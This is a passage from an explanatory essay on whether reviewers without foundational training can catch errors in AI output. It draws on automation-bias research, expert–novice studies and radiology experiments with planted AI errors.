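# Fragile expertise: can people who skip foundational training supervise AI output and catch its errors?

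## What is the worry about people who supervise AI without first learning the work?

AI systems now produce code, legal drafts, medical assessments and office documents, and the people who use them increasingly review such work instead of doing it themselves. Employers commonly rely on this review to catch the system's mistakes, but some reviewers have never learned to do the work they check. Writers in medicine, software and education argue that such reviewers will miss the errors that matter most, because people learn to spot a bad diagnosis or an insecure program by making diagnoses and writing programs.

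*A new worst coder has entered the chat* (2025) describes how a writer at Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, had an AI tool called Bolt build an app for reviewing terrible public bathrooms. She could not code and did not know where to find her computer's terminal. Bolt produced a first version in about ten minutes, but it did not work. She spent about 45 minutes pasting error messages she did not understand back into the chat until it worked, and her coworkers began entering bathrooms. Then she showed the app to Ryan Donovan, a colleague with more technical knowledge. He opened the test page, used the browser's inspect function and immediately told her that nothing stopped outsiders from accessing the app's stored data. He had not looked at the code, but friends who did found it nearly unreadable and noticed that it had no unit tests, the small automatic checks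 that programmers write for parts of a program.

She had checked the app the only way she could, by confirming that it launched, took a review and no longer showed red messages. Those checks could not reveal a missing access control, which produces no red message. Still, the friends who found the further faults were all junior developers, so she lacked only a fairly modest amount of training. The stakes were also low. Fowler, in *Vibe Coding*, considers building software by prompting, without looking at the code, perfect for people with no programming knowledge who want an application for their own use.

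When software holds other people's data, an unchecked fault can harm them too. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a social network for AI agents whose founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. A missing access rule left 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages open to anyone who found a key in the site's public files. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other applications built this way. Nobody has established whether the founder would have recognised the gap had he read the code, so Moltbook is evidence of the harm an unchecked fault can do, but much weaker evidence about whether novices can catch one.

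### The terms

A *reviewer* is a person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's work. A *novice* is a person with little training in the task at hand, even if they are an expert in another field, so a senior litigator checking a spreadsheet model is a novice. *Foundational training* is the practice by which a person learns to do a kind of work without AI help.

Some errors take more knowledge to catch than others. A *hallucination* is baseless content that an AI system states as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. A layperson who thinks to look up the case can find that it isn't real. A *structural error* is a fault in the method, logic or design of a piece of work, and it can exist even when every sentence or line looks correct. The unprotected data in the bathroom app is one example. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review tools and so has an interest in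 the subject, described another to Fortune (2026), in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked perfectly valid but rested on a faulty basis.

Two rates measure how well someone reviews AI output. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. If a reviewer gets 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and flags 15 of the faulty ones and 8 of the 80 correct ones, the detection rate is 75% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error but doesn't help anyone tell faulty outputs from correct ones.

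*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, divides it into omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where wrong advice replaces a correct judgement. Strictly speaking, the writer with the bathroom app showed neither, because the contrary evidence was in a browser panel she did not know how to read. Over-trust and lack of knowledge look alike from outside because both let bad output through, but telling people to be more careful can help only with over-trust.

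### The argument

The worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI output contains errors that look right.
2. Finding those errors takes knowledge of the work.
3. People acquire that knowledge by doing the work unaided.
4. People entering these occupations now do less of it unaided.

Therefore future reviewers will miss errors, and will not notice that they are missing them.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Premise 1 no longer supports the worry if AI systems become so accurate that the remaining errors do too little harm to justify the checking, or if those errors are obvious. Premise 2 is false for tasks that are easier to check than to do. For example, anyone can run a sorting program on a list and see whether the list comes out in order.

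Premise 3 fails if people can learn the work while using AI. The bathroom-app writer offers a counterexample, a friend with a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics who had to learn to code quickly and used AI tools as a tutor. When he could not work out a bug, he had Google's Gemini explain it, and the explanation helped him the next time he met a similar one. This is one man's account of his own learning, and most beginners do not have a physics doctorate. Shen and Tamkin's coding-skills experiment is a more direct test. Premise 4 depends on schools and employers, who could choose to protect unaided practice. People often cite the fall in entry-level employment to support this premise, but hiring fewer beginners is different from letting beginners practise less.

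The last clause of the conclusion matters because reviewers who don't know they are out of their depth have no reason to ask for help, and they may not find out about a missed error for months. The writer did know, so she went to Donovan. Experienced people miss errors too, so the argument matters in practice only if novices miss considerably more of them, or worse ones.

### Bainbridge's version

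Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described most of this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator. In practice, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

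Bainbridge argued that operators can't spot faults unless they know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, the variables have to follow a particular course over time, so a reading that is fine early in the run may be a fault later, and the operator needs special training or displays to tell. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to judge the computer. The operator can't retrace the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for making those decisions, Bainbridge saw no basis on which the operator could accept some and refuse others, and she called the task impossible.

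Bainbridge also argued that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. She wrote that understanding of the process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it. The operators of 1983 had run their plants by hand before automation arrived. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. This was a forecast, and she gave no data for it. Today's worry about people who supervise AI is much the same forecast about a different kind of work.

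Part of her argument applies poorly to people who review AI output. Her operators faced a running plant and sometimes had only minutes or seconds to respond, while someone reviewing a contract can take an afternoon and call a colleague. But the reviewer is worse off in another way, because a legal memo or a treatment plan has no target values like those that engineers can display next to a plant's actual ones. She also didn't think better automation would remove the problem. She thought the most successful systems, those that rarely need a human, might need the greatest investment in training the human.

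Senior professionals who learned the work before the tools came are today's closest equivalent to her former manual operators. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, drawing on the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. Such a rule would work as long as there are senior engineers who once wrote code themselves.

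### Never-skilling, deskilling and mis-skilling

Bainbridge used the word "deskilled" to describe a job that automation had reduced to monitoring, whoever held it. Current writers, most of them in medicine, usually apply it to the person, and they have added two related terms. *Deskilling* is losing a skill because AI now does the work, as when a cardiologist can no longer read a heart tracing without the software's suggestion. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which one would have learned it, as when a resident always has the suggestion and never learns to read a tracing. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. *Mis-skilling* is learning an AI system's errors as correct practice, as when a resident picks up a wrong rule from the software about which tracings are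 abnormal.

Greengrass credits the three terms to Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, whose short piece in The Lancet of 18 October 2025 names them all in one sentence (extract in HIFA's *The Lancet*, 2025). That attribution looks wrong, because a review in the New England Journal of Medicine had set out the same three about two months earlier. The summary by Ethical Psychology (2026) gives the review's definitions, which limit deskilling to newly acquired reasoning skills. The vocabulary is also unsettled, as *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for much the same thing as never-skilling.

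The main worry about reviewers without foundational training is never-skilling, which means never acquiring the skill at all. *Flight rules for clinical AI* calls never-skilling and mis-skilling the more fundamental concern for younger clinicians, who may have no earlier competence to lose. A single test of *unaided performance*, meaning what a person can do without the AI, may not distinguish never-skilling from deskilling, the loss of a skill, because people in both groups would fail it. Greengrass proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that someone who once had the skill should relearn it quickly, while someone who never had it should show no such advantage. If he is right, a refresher course could restore a deskilled reviewer, but a never-skilled one would need the original training.

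Never-skilling may also damage the habit of checking. Cottingham (2026) reports that Liu and his team propose a "calibration deficit" as one of its causes, meaning that learners do not know when to trust an output and when to verify it by other means. Mis-skilling is arguably worse for a reviewer than the other two, because someone who learned what counts as correct from the system will judge its errors to be correct.

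### The argument today

*The AI Expertise Paradox*, a commentary from Queen's University in Ontario published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the tools that let novices perform more like experts also make them less likely to become experts. Unlike Bainbridge's argument, this one also relies on incentives. Promotion in many professions depends on early output, such as papers published or briefs written, so a beginner who stops to master the material risks falling behind one who lets AI produce the work. Skipping the training may therefore be sensible for each person who does it.

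People who skip foundational training might develop "fragile expertise", a term with no settled definition that loosely means competence that holds only while the AI is right and the case is routine. The BMJ piece similarly warns that oversight "becomes fragile" when junior clinicians' own reasoning is underdeveloped. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, describe clinicians who excel in tightly defined, well-supported situations but struggle with ambiguous or novel ones. They also acknowledge that systematic evidence on AI-related deskilling in healthcare is limited.

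One objection is that people said the same about calculators and medical imaging. Sketchy, a company that sells an AI tool for medical education, relays the reply Ke and colleagues gave in Nature Medicine that earlier tools changed the clinician's thinking without removing it, since a CT scan still needs an expert to interpret it, whereas current AI models can carry out the whole path from diagnosis to treatment. That distinction is fair, but it shows only that AI could take over the thinking, not how much of it clinicians actually hand over. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists a more hopeful possible outcome, "restructuring", in which a physician's core competence moves from memorising to validating what the AI produces. This assumes that people can learn to validate without much practice at producing, which contradicts premises 2 and 3.

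In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion piece whose byline also credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, Stein argues that automation bias in experts is "dangerous but somewhat bounded" because experts keep the skills needed to notice an error. A physician, for example, can usually tell that a recommendation is clinically implausible. For many everyday users, Stein writes, "that safeguard does not exist". They may not know what a good answer looks like, or even that something has gone wrong, so they judge answers by their fluency and polish.

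The claim is plausible, but Stein offers no measurements to support it. He also mentions physicians who changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones after consulting software, and pilots who followed false alerts against their own instruments, so the bound cannot be very tight. Greengrass gives a reason to doubt that the bound is a property of the person at all, which is that a clinician's expertise is uneven across their practice. A consultant with thirty years' experience who meets an unfamiliar presentation is in something like a novice's position for that case.

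## Why would finding an error require knowing the work?

People find errors by comparison. A *record check* compares the output with an outside record, such as a court database or a bank statement. A *consistency check* compares parts of the output with each other, such as a figure in a summary with the same figure in a table. A *knowledge check* compares the output with the reviewer's own idea of what a right answer looks like. Record checks and consistency checks mostly take time and care, while a knowledge check takes expertise. So premise 2, that finding errors takes knowledge of the work, is true only of errors that only a knowledge check would reveal.

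### One analysis with three errors

Suppose a school authority wants to know whether tutoring improves exam results. It picks 200 of its 400 pupils at random, tutors them for a year and asks an AI to analyse everyone's scores. The AI's write-up contains three errors.

The AI supports its method by citing a 2019 study that does not exist. A reviewer can catch this with a record check, because a search for the title will find nothing. The AI also reports 400 pupils, but the three schools in its table have 150, 130 and 110, which adds up to 390. Anyone who adds up the column will catch this error, so this consistency check requires no statistics.

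The remaining error is in the main finding. The AI writes that tutoring made no difference once it had adjusted for homework, meaning that it compared only pupils who did similar amounts. The scores were these:

| | Regular homework | Little homework | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 180 pupils, average 70 | 20 pupils, average 50 | 68 |
| Not tutored | 100 pupils, average 70 | 100 pupils, average 50 | 60 |

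Because the authority chose at random whom to tutor, the eight-point difference between 68 and 60 is a fair estimate of the tutoring's effect. But within each homework column the two groups have the same average, so adjusting for homework reduces the difference to zero. The AI calculated this adjustment correctly but should not have made it. The tutoring raised scores by changing how much homework the pupils did, so adjusting for homework removes the benefit that the authority wanted to measure.

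Nothing on the page reveals the error. Adjusting for other factors is usually good practice, so a reviewer who knows a little statistics may find it reassuring. To object, the reviewer has to know that an analyst estimating the full effect of a treatment shouldn't adjust for something the treatment changed. A teacher with no statistics might also object, because the tutoring was meant to get pupils to do their homework. That is also knowledge of the work, though few employers would think to ask for it in someone who checks statistics.

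The boundaries between the checks aren't sharp. If the AI had cited a real study that contradicted its claim, the reviewer would have to read and understand the study. An expert can also turn a knowledge check into a record check by writing the knowledge down, for example as a checklist question about every adjustment or as an automated test. An outsider can then apply the check, but it will catch only the mistakes the expert foresaw.

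Omissions are harder to find than any of these errors. Suppose 30 tutored pupils dropped out before the exam and the AI left them out of the analysis without saying so. If they were the weakest pupils, the tutored average would look better than it should, yet every sentence in the write-up could be true and every column could add up. The reviewer would have to expect a line about dropouts and notice that it was missing. A record check could catch the omission by comparing the table with the enrolment list, but the reviewer would need a reason to check the list. The bathroom app's missing access control was the same kind of fault.

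### What novices and experts see in the same problem

The best-known experiment on how experts and novices see a problem differently comes from physics teaching. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the cards by how they would solve the problems. They withheld pencil and paper so that nobody could solve the problems first.

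The two groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for the doctoral students and 8.6 for the undergraduates, though the doctoral students took longer over the first sort, 45 seconds a problem against 30. Both groups sorted the cards almost the same way a second time, so the undergraduates weren't guessing, but they grouped the problems by different features than the doctoral students did. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven put together two about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved with conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues call a problem's objects, terms and layout its surface structure, and the physical law that governs the solution its deep structure.

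A second study used 20 new problems in which the same objects appeared with different laws. One undergraduate filed two of them under "conservation of energy" because the text mentioned energy, although both were about conservation of momentum. A reviewer could make a similar mistake with AI output that has the right vocabulary but the wrong principle. Someone who goes by the surface would group the tutoring analysis with careful studies that control for other factors, while a statistician would group it with studies whose adjustments remove the effect being measured.

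That step from sorting to reviewing is an inference, since Chi and colleagues did not ask anybody to find an error. Their second study also describes individual sorters, and even the graduate student disagreed with the researchers' classification in four places. The basic contrast has lasted, though. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, credits the original paper with firmly establishing it and prompting many follow-up studies. Mason and Singh (2013), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the exercise with three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and found a much wider spread of expertise among beginners than the 1981 results suggest. Some people with only one course may already look past a problem's surface features, so a job title or a transcript is a poor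 guide to who can review what.

### Judging answers, one's own and other people's

Having people mark answers tests premise 2 more directly. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that producing a right answer often takes the same skills as recognising one. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't notice when someone else does.

In one study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, researchers invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top, and asked each to grade five tests that other students had taken. The top group's grades followed the real scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. Across the five tests, the bottom group misjudged scores by a total of 17.4 questions, or about 3.5 per test, while the top group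 misjudged them by 9.2, or just under 2 per test. This task is close to what a reviewer does, but only 36 students did the grading, and the top group made mistakes too.

Another of their experiments changed how much people knew about a logic puzzle in which the player sees four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule. Among 140 students, those in the bottom quarter solved on average 0.3 of ten puzzles and believed they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of the students about ten minutes of training from a packet and asked everyone to mark which of their own answers were right. In the bottom quarter, the trained students correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers. The untrained students correctly judged 3.5, worse than tossing a coin. They consistently applied a wrong idea of the right answer, as a mis-skilled reviewer would.

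Students were randomly assigned to get the packet, so this is good evidence that knowledge improves error detection. It offers less support for premise 3, that people acquire such knowledge by doing the work unaided, because these students acquired it by reading for ten minutes. But a single technique solves all the card puzzles, and little professional work is like that.

The paper is famous for a different claim, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect, that the least able overestimate themselves the most because they can't see their own mistakes. There is a serious statistical objection to this claim. People's guesses about their own scores follow the real scores only loosely, so the guesses of any very low-scoring group will tend to be closer to the average than their scores are. Someone at the bottom of a scale also has almost no room to guess too low. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this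 objection and replied that the bottom quarter's guesses were nearly four times as far off as the top quarter's, and that regression toward the average can't explain why training changed the guesses. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* (2020) also cites the grading and training experiments as evidence against the statistical explanation.

The reply hasn't settled the matter. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explain the pattern without psychology, using a model that accounts for the limits of the scale. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) measured skill on a separate set of trials to avoid part of the problem. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, but the analysis attributed this overwhelmingly to their performance scores and only negligibly to poor self-knowledge. *No strong support for a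 Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) found no strong evidence of the effect in that domain.

The claim that novices are especially blind to their own limits is therefore weak support for the idea that future reviewers won't notice what they miss. The grading experiment is stronger evidence, because it compared students' marks for other people's tests with the real scores and did not rely on self-assessment. Kruger and Dunning also say that people overestimate themselves only when they know enough to come up with an answer that seems right to them. Hardly anyone thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs, for example. By that reasoning, the writer with the bathroom app, who knew she couldn't read code, was safer than someone halfway through a programming course.

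### Learners who study mistakes

Teachers sometimes give students worked solutions that contain errors, hoping they will learn from finding them. Große and Renkl (2007) tried this with probability problems. Learners who already knew a fair amount benefited more than those who knew little. The less knowledgeable learners did better when the researchers marked where the error was, so it seems they could not find it alone.

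The knowledge needed to find an error also depends on the kind of error. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students example programs with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. Novices found the syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language, but the logic errors were too difficult for them to detect and fix. (The paper refers to syntax as the structure of the code, but what we call structural errors here correspond to its logic errors.) A beginner can check a line against the rules of the language, which are short and written down. To see that the logic is wrong, the beginner has to work out what the program should have done.

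Even people who know a subject can miss errors in it. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. This "Moses illusion" occurs because Moses is similar enough to Noah for the question to sound right. People seldom miss the error when the name has nothing to do with the Bible. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave similar questions to graduate students in history and biology, who caught more of the errors in their own subject but still missed some.

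Premise 1 implies that AI output will contain false statements that resemble the true ones. Foundational training can give reviewers the knowledge they lack, but it does less to make them recall it.

### When checking is easier than doing

A finished Sudoku is the standard counterexample to premise 2. Solving one can take an hour, but a child can check the grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Similarly, if a program comes with a complete set of tests, someone who couldn't write the program can check it by running them.

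Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, from consumer products to academic peer review. His plan depended on this because it relied on people to supervise AI systems that do research. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, disagreed in a post that year, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He pointed out that the intuition comes largely from computer science, from a class of problems that theorists define as having solutions that are easy to verify. That checking is easier than solving for those problems is little evidence that it is easier for others.

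Wentworth's objection seems right within its limits. A Sudoku is easy to check because its rules are short and fully define a correct solution. No such list of rules exists for a data analysis or a treatment plan, and only an expert could write one. With programs, a lot depends on whether the tests are complete. The bathroom app passed every test its maker knew how to run, but those may not have been all the tests it needed.

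A reviewer can reject a piece of work after finding one serious fault, which an outsider may well stumble on, but has to be reasonably sure there are none before accepting it. Leike's argument is therefore more convincing for rejection, but reviewers of AI output spend much of their time accepting work.

Even so, outsiders can check parts of a lot of ordinary work. *Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI* (Siu and Fok, 2025) draws on two studies of people who work with documents. In one, people using an AI tool that linked each answer to a highlighted passage in the source finished search tasks 16% faster than people working by hand, with no significant difference in accuracy. Most of them still opened a document. In the other, researchers who write survey articles welcomed AI help with extracting data but wanted to keep the interpretation for themselves. Siu and Fok conclude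 that tracing an answer to its source works for routine output, but that checking a synthesis takes deeper engagement with the material. Looking up the individual sources, they add, may not show whether a broader interpretation is sound. The second study reports what experts prefer and doesn't measure how many errors anyone caught. But it suggests that the need to know the work can vary even within one document, where the figures may be easy to verify and the conclusion hard.

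Defenders of untrained reviewers can also point to editors and managers, who oversee work outside their expertise partly by judging the worker. A newspaper editor publishes articles on subjects she has never studied, and a hospital director answers for surgery he can't perform. They know a worker's record, ask for second opinions and question people who have reputations to lose. Managers can do some of this with AI systems, which also have track records and whose output can be shown to a specialist. But an AI system has no career at stake, and a confident tone is a poor sign that its answer is right. If a manager relies on a specialist to check the output, someone still has to know the work.

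Kruger and Dunning explain how another such group, sports coaches, can teach at a level they can't play at. These coaches understand the game but lack the height or speed to play it that well. They make the same point about art appraisers, who can judge calligraphy without having the steady hand to produce it. In grammar and logic, by contrast, doing the work and judging it take the same knowledge, so a person who lacks that knowledge can do neither. Legal drafting, diagnosis and data analysis seem much closer to grammar than to sports.

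### Orchestration expertise

Rousse and Scapini (2026) go further in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, arguing that supervising work one can't do is becoming a form of expertise in its own right. They define this "orchestration expertise" as the ability to guide an AI system, judge what it produces and take responsibility for the result. Rousse is a philosopher at Berkeley, and Scapini works for Anchorsite AI.

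Their main example is Maya (not her real name), an accountant at a restaurant chain and a client of one of the two. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue-analysis system in Power BI, a data-visualisation program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT and nothing worked. Then she began asking it to explain the steps, and she compared everything it produced with her own Excel reports and the company's accounts. Sometimes she asked for particular days and got figures for the whole fiscal year, but she caught the error because she knew roughly what the numbers should be. When ChatGPT kept repeating unhelpful answers, she turned to a WhatsApp group of people with the same problem, where a controller in Mexico City showed her how he had structured his data. She now produces complex code without understanding its syntax as a programmer would.

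Maya is a novice at programming but an expert in restaurant accounts, and the errors she caught were in the accounts. She had a trustworthy record to compare the output with, and after fifteen years of experience she could recognize an odd figure. Her checks would be much less likely to catch a fault that leaves today's totals correct, such as a formula that will break when the chain opens a branch in another currency, or a dashboard that strangers can open. For those she would need someone who knows software. Her case shows that a reviewer can find errors without being able to produce the work, but she had to know a lot about what the work was for.

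Rousse and Scapini themselves intend their three stages for people who already have some grounding in the field. In the first, awakening, a practitioner realises that her old skills no longer cover the job. In calibration she learns by testing where the AI is reliable, and in reimagination she asks whether the job should keep its present form. For beginners they want an apprenticeship with human mentors, in which a novice accountant would do enough reconciliations by hand to develop a sense of when something is off, but not all of them. They also warn that AI may eliminate the junior jobs in which people have acquired that sense. Their paper interprets a few cases and doesn't measure how well orchestrators find errors.

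In one place they stretch the term "orchestrator" a long way, to include Scapini's eight-year-old daughter, who made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and the music generator Suno. They count her because she could tell when the lyrics failed to express what she wanted, but she was the only authority on what she wanted. Premise 2 applies when the output has to be right for someone else, so it doesn't apply to the many people who use AI for things of this kind.

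### The arithmetic of review

How much a reviewer's lack of knowledge matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs. A novice reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs, while an expert catches 70% and wrongly flags 4%.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs | Faults caught | Faults passed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
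|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15 | 35 | 95 | 15 of 110 |
| Expert | 50 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 35 of 73 |
| Novice | 10 | 3 | 7 | 99 | 3 of 102 |
| Expert | 10 | 7 | 3 | about 40 | 7 of about 47 |

Of 50 faulty outputs, the novice misses 35 and the expert misses 15. The novice also creates more work for other people, because 95 of the novice's 110 flags are wrong and somebody has to check each one. A colleague who gets such a list every week may well stop reading it. About half of the expert's flags are right, so they are worth following up.

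When only ten outputs are faulty, the novice still passes more than twice as many faults as the expert, but the difference shrinks from 20 to four. Whether an employer should pay for the expert then depends on how much harm a fault would do, since four wrong drug doses matter more than four clumsy sentences. Even the expert's flags are now mostly false alarms, because so few outputs are faulty.

A better AI system can also reduce the number of missed errors as much as a better reviewer can. If the number of faulty outputs fell from 50 to about 21, the novice would pass 15, as many as the expert passed before. This is the strongest reason to think the worry will fade as AI systems improve. But the calculation assumes that the novice still detects 30% of faulty outputs. That rate will fall if AI systems stop inventing citations and getting totals wrong before they stop making mistakes like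 the homework adjustment, because the remaining faults will be the ones a novice is least able to find.

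## In medicine, do inexperienced reviewers miss more AI errors?

That example used invented detection rates, but researchers have measured some in medicine. Several teams have run *planted-error experiments*, in which they give reviewers outputs known to be wrong and count the misses. Others have shown doctors mistakes that real AI systems made. In most of this work, a program marks or classifies something on a scan, and a clinician decides whether to agree.

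The "inexperienced" reviewers in these studies range from first-year radiography students to specialists with ten years in practice. None had skipped their training, though the juniors had completed less of it so far. The studies are therefore relevant to premise 2, that finding errors takes knowledge of the work, but provide little evidence on premise 3, that people acquire this knowledge by working unaided.

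### Mammograms with planted errors

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like an AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers controlled its suggestions. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

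Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group, shown here with the results:

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
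| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category two to three times on average, and very experienced ones five to six times. When the suggestions were right, all three groups scored within three points of each other, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have distinguished radiologists with five months of experience from those with eleven years. The term "fragile expertise" loosely describes this pattern.

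Less experienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. On the study's measure of this bias, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. In a clinic, such errors lead to further tests for healthy women.

The table doesn't show how much bad advice lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, because nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Summaries of the study often say that these radiologists' accuracy "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8%, but the first figure is for mammograms with right suggestions and the second is for different mammograms with wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have got 50% right, then good suggestions added about 30 points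 and bad ones removed about 30, which is half of the 60-point difference. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

Without an unaided arm, we also can't tell whether the very experienced radiologists did better because they resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more or because they were better at reading those 12 images. Either explanation would support premise 2, but only the first would mean they were less prone to automation bias. The scoring is stricter than a detection rate, because a radiologist who rejected the wrong suggestion but then chose a different wrong category still counted as incorrect.

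*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives two further reasons not to apply these numbers to a clinic: the readings had no consequences for patients, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients. If a system were wrong on 20 of 1,000 mammograms and the rates in the table held, inexperienced radiologists would misrate about 16 of the 20 and very experienced ones about 11. But the rates might not hold, because radiologists who see one error a week may stop looking for them, whereas errors in three of every ten cases give them a chance to become suspicious.

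The high error rate allows a useful comparison with no review at all. Copying every AI suggestion would have given the right answer on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the scores in the table apply evenly to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. On these figures, the inexperienced reviewers made the output worse, and even the very experienced ones barely improved it.

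The inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have made them more likely to follow bad suggestions. A beginner who doubts her own reading has some reason to defer to a system that has just made ten correct suggestions in a row. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing less from the effect of being less confident, and the two would need different remedies.

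The study's lead author said he expected the AI to influence less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that it also affected highly experienced ones. His comments appear in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the highly experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

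### Brain scans with a real system's mistakes

A smaller study from Munich, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), included readings done without AI, which the mammography experiment lacked. It used a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The researchers picked 20 scans from a practice that used the program routinely. In ten of them, the program had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

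Nine radiologists read all 20 scans twice, once with the program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with six to twelve months of neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. They gave each stretch of artery one of four ratings, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

Where the program falsely marked an aneurysm, residents reading without it were certain there was none in 19 of 30 readings (63.3%). When they saw the false marks, they were certain in only 7 of 30 (23.3%). The certified radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change that was not statistically significant, and the neuroradiologists stayed at 19.

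Part of the residents' shift was from "certainly not" to "likely not", which shows doubt but isn't yet a mistake. But it led them to recommend more follow-up MRIs, for 21 of the false findings compared with 9 when reading alone. The neuroradiologists' MRI recommendations fell from 8 to 6.

Each group had only three people, though, so one unusually suggestible resident or one very stubborn neuroradiologist could account for much of the difference. The significance test treats the residents' 30 readings as independent, but the same three people made all of them.

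The program also helped the residents, who missed nearly a third of the real aneurysms when reading alone but none when using it. They also read each scan about a minute faster with it. Most hospitals would probably accept the dozen extra MRI recommendations in this set of scans in return for eleven fewer missed aneurysms.

The trade-off looks worse outside the experiment, where aneurysms are much rarer. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence at about 2%, so about 20 in 1,000 people would have one. A program that wrongly marked 5% of the other 980 would produce 49 false findings. Most of the reviewer's work would then be dismissing false marks, which the residents did badly.

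The researchers did not select scans for aneurysms that the program had missed, so we can't tell from the study whether residents would have overlooked them too. Many of the radiologists trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the program to catch everything, and they worried little about misses. Experience may not protect against overlooking what an AI has missed. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that an AI had missed when they had its help than when they worked alone.

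A reviewer may recognise that a mark is false and still accept it. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences.

### X-rays and an AI that was often wrong

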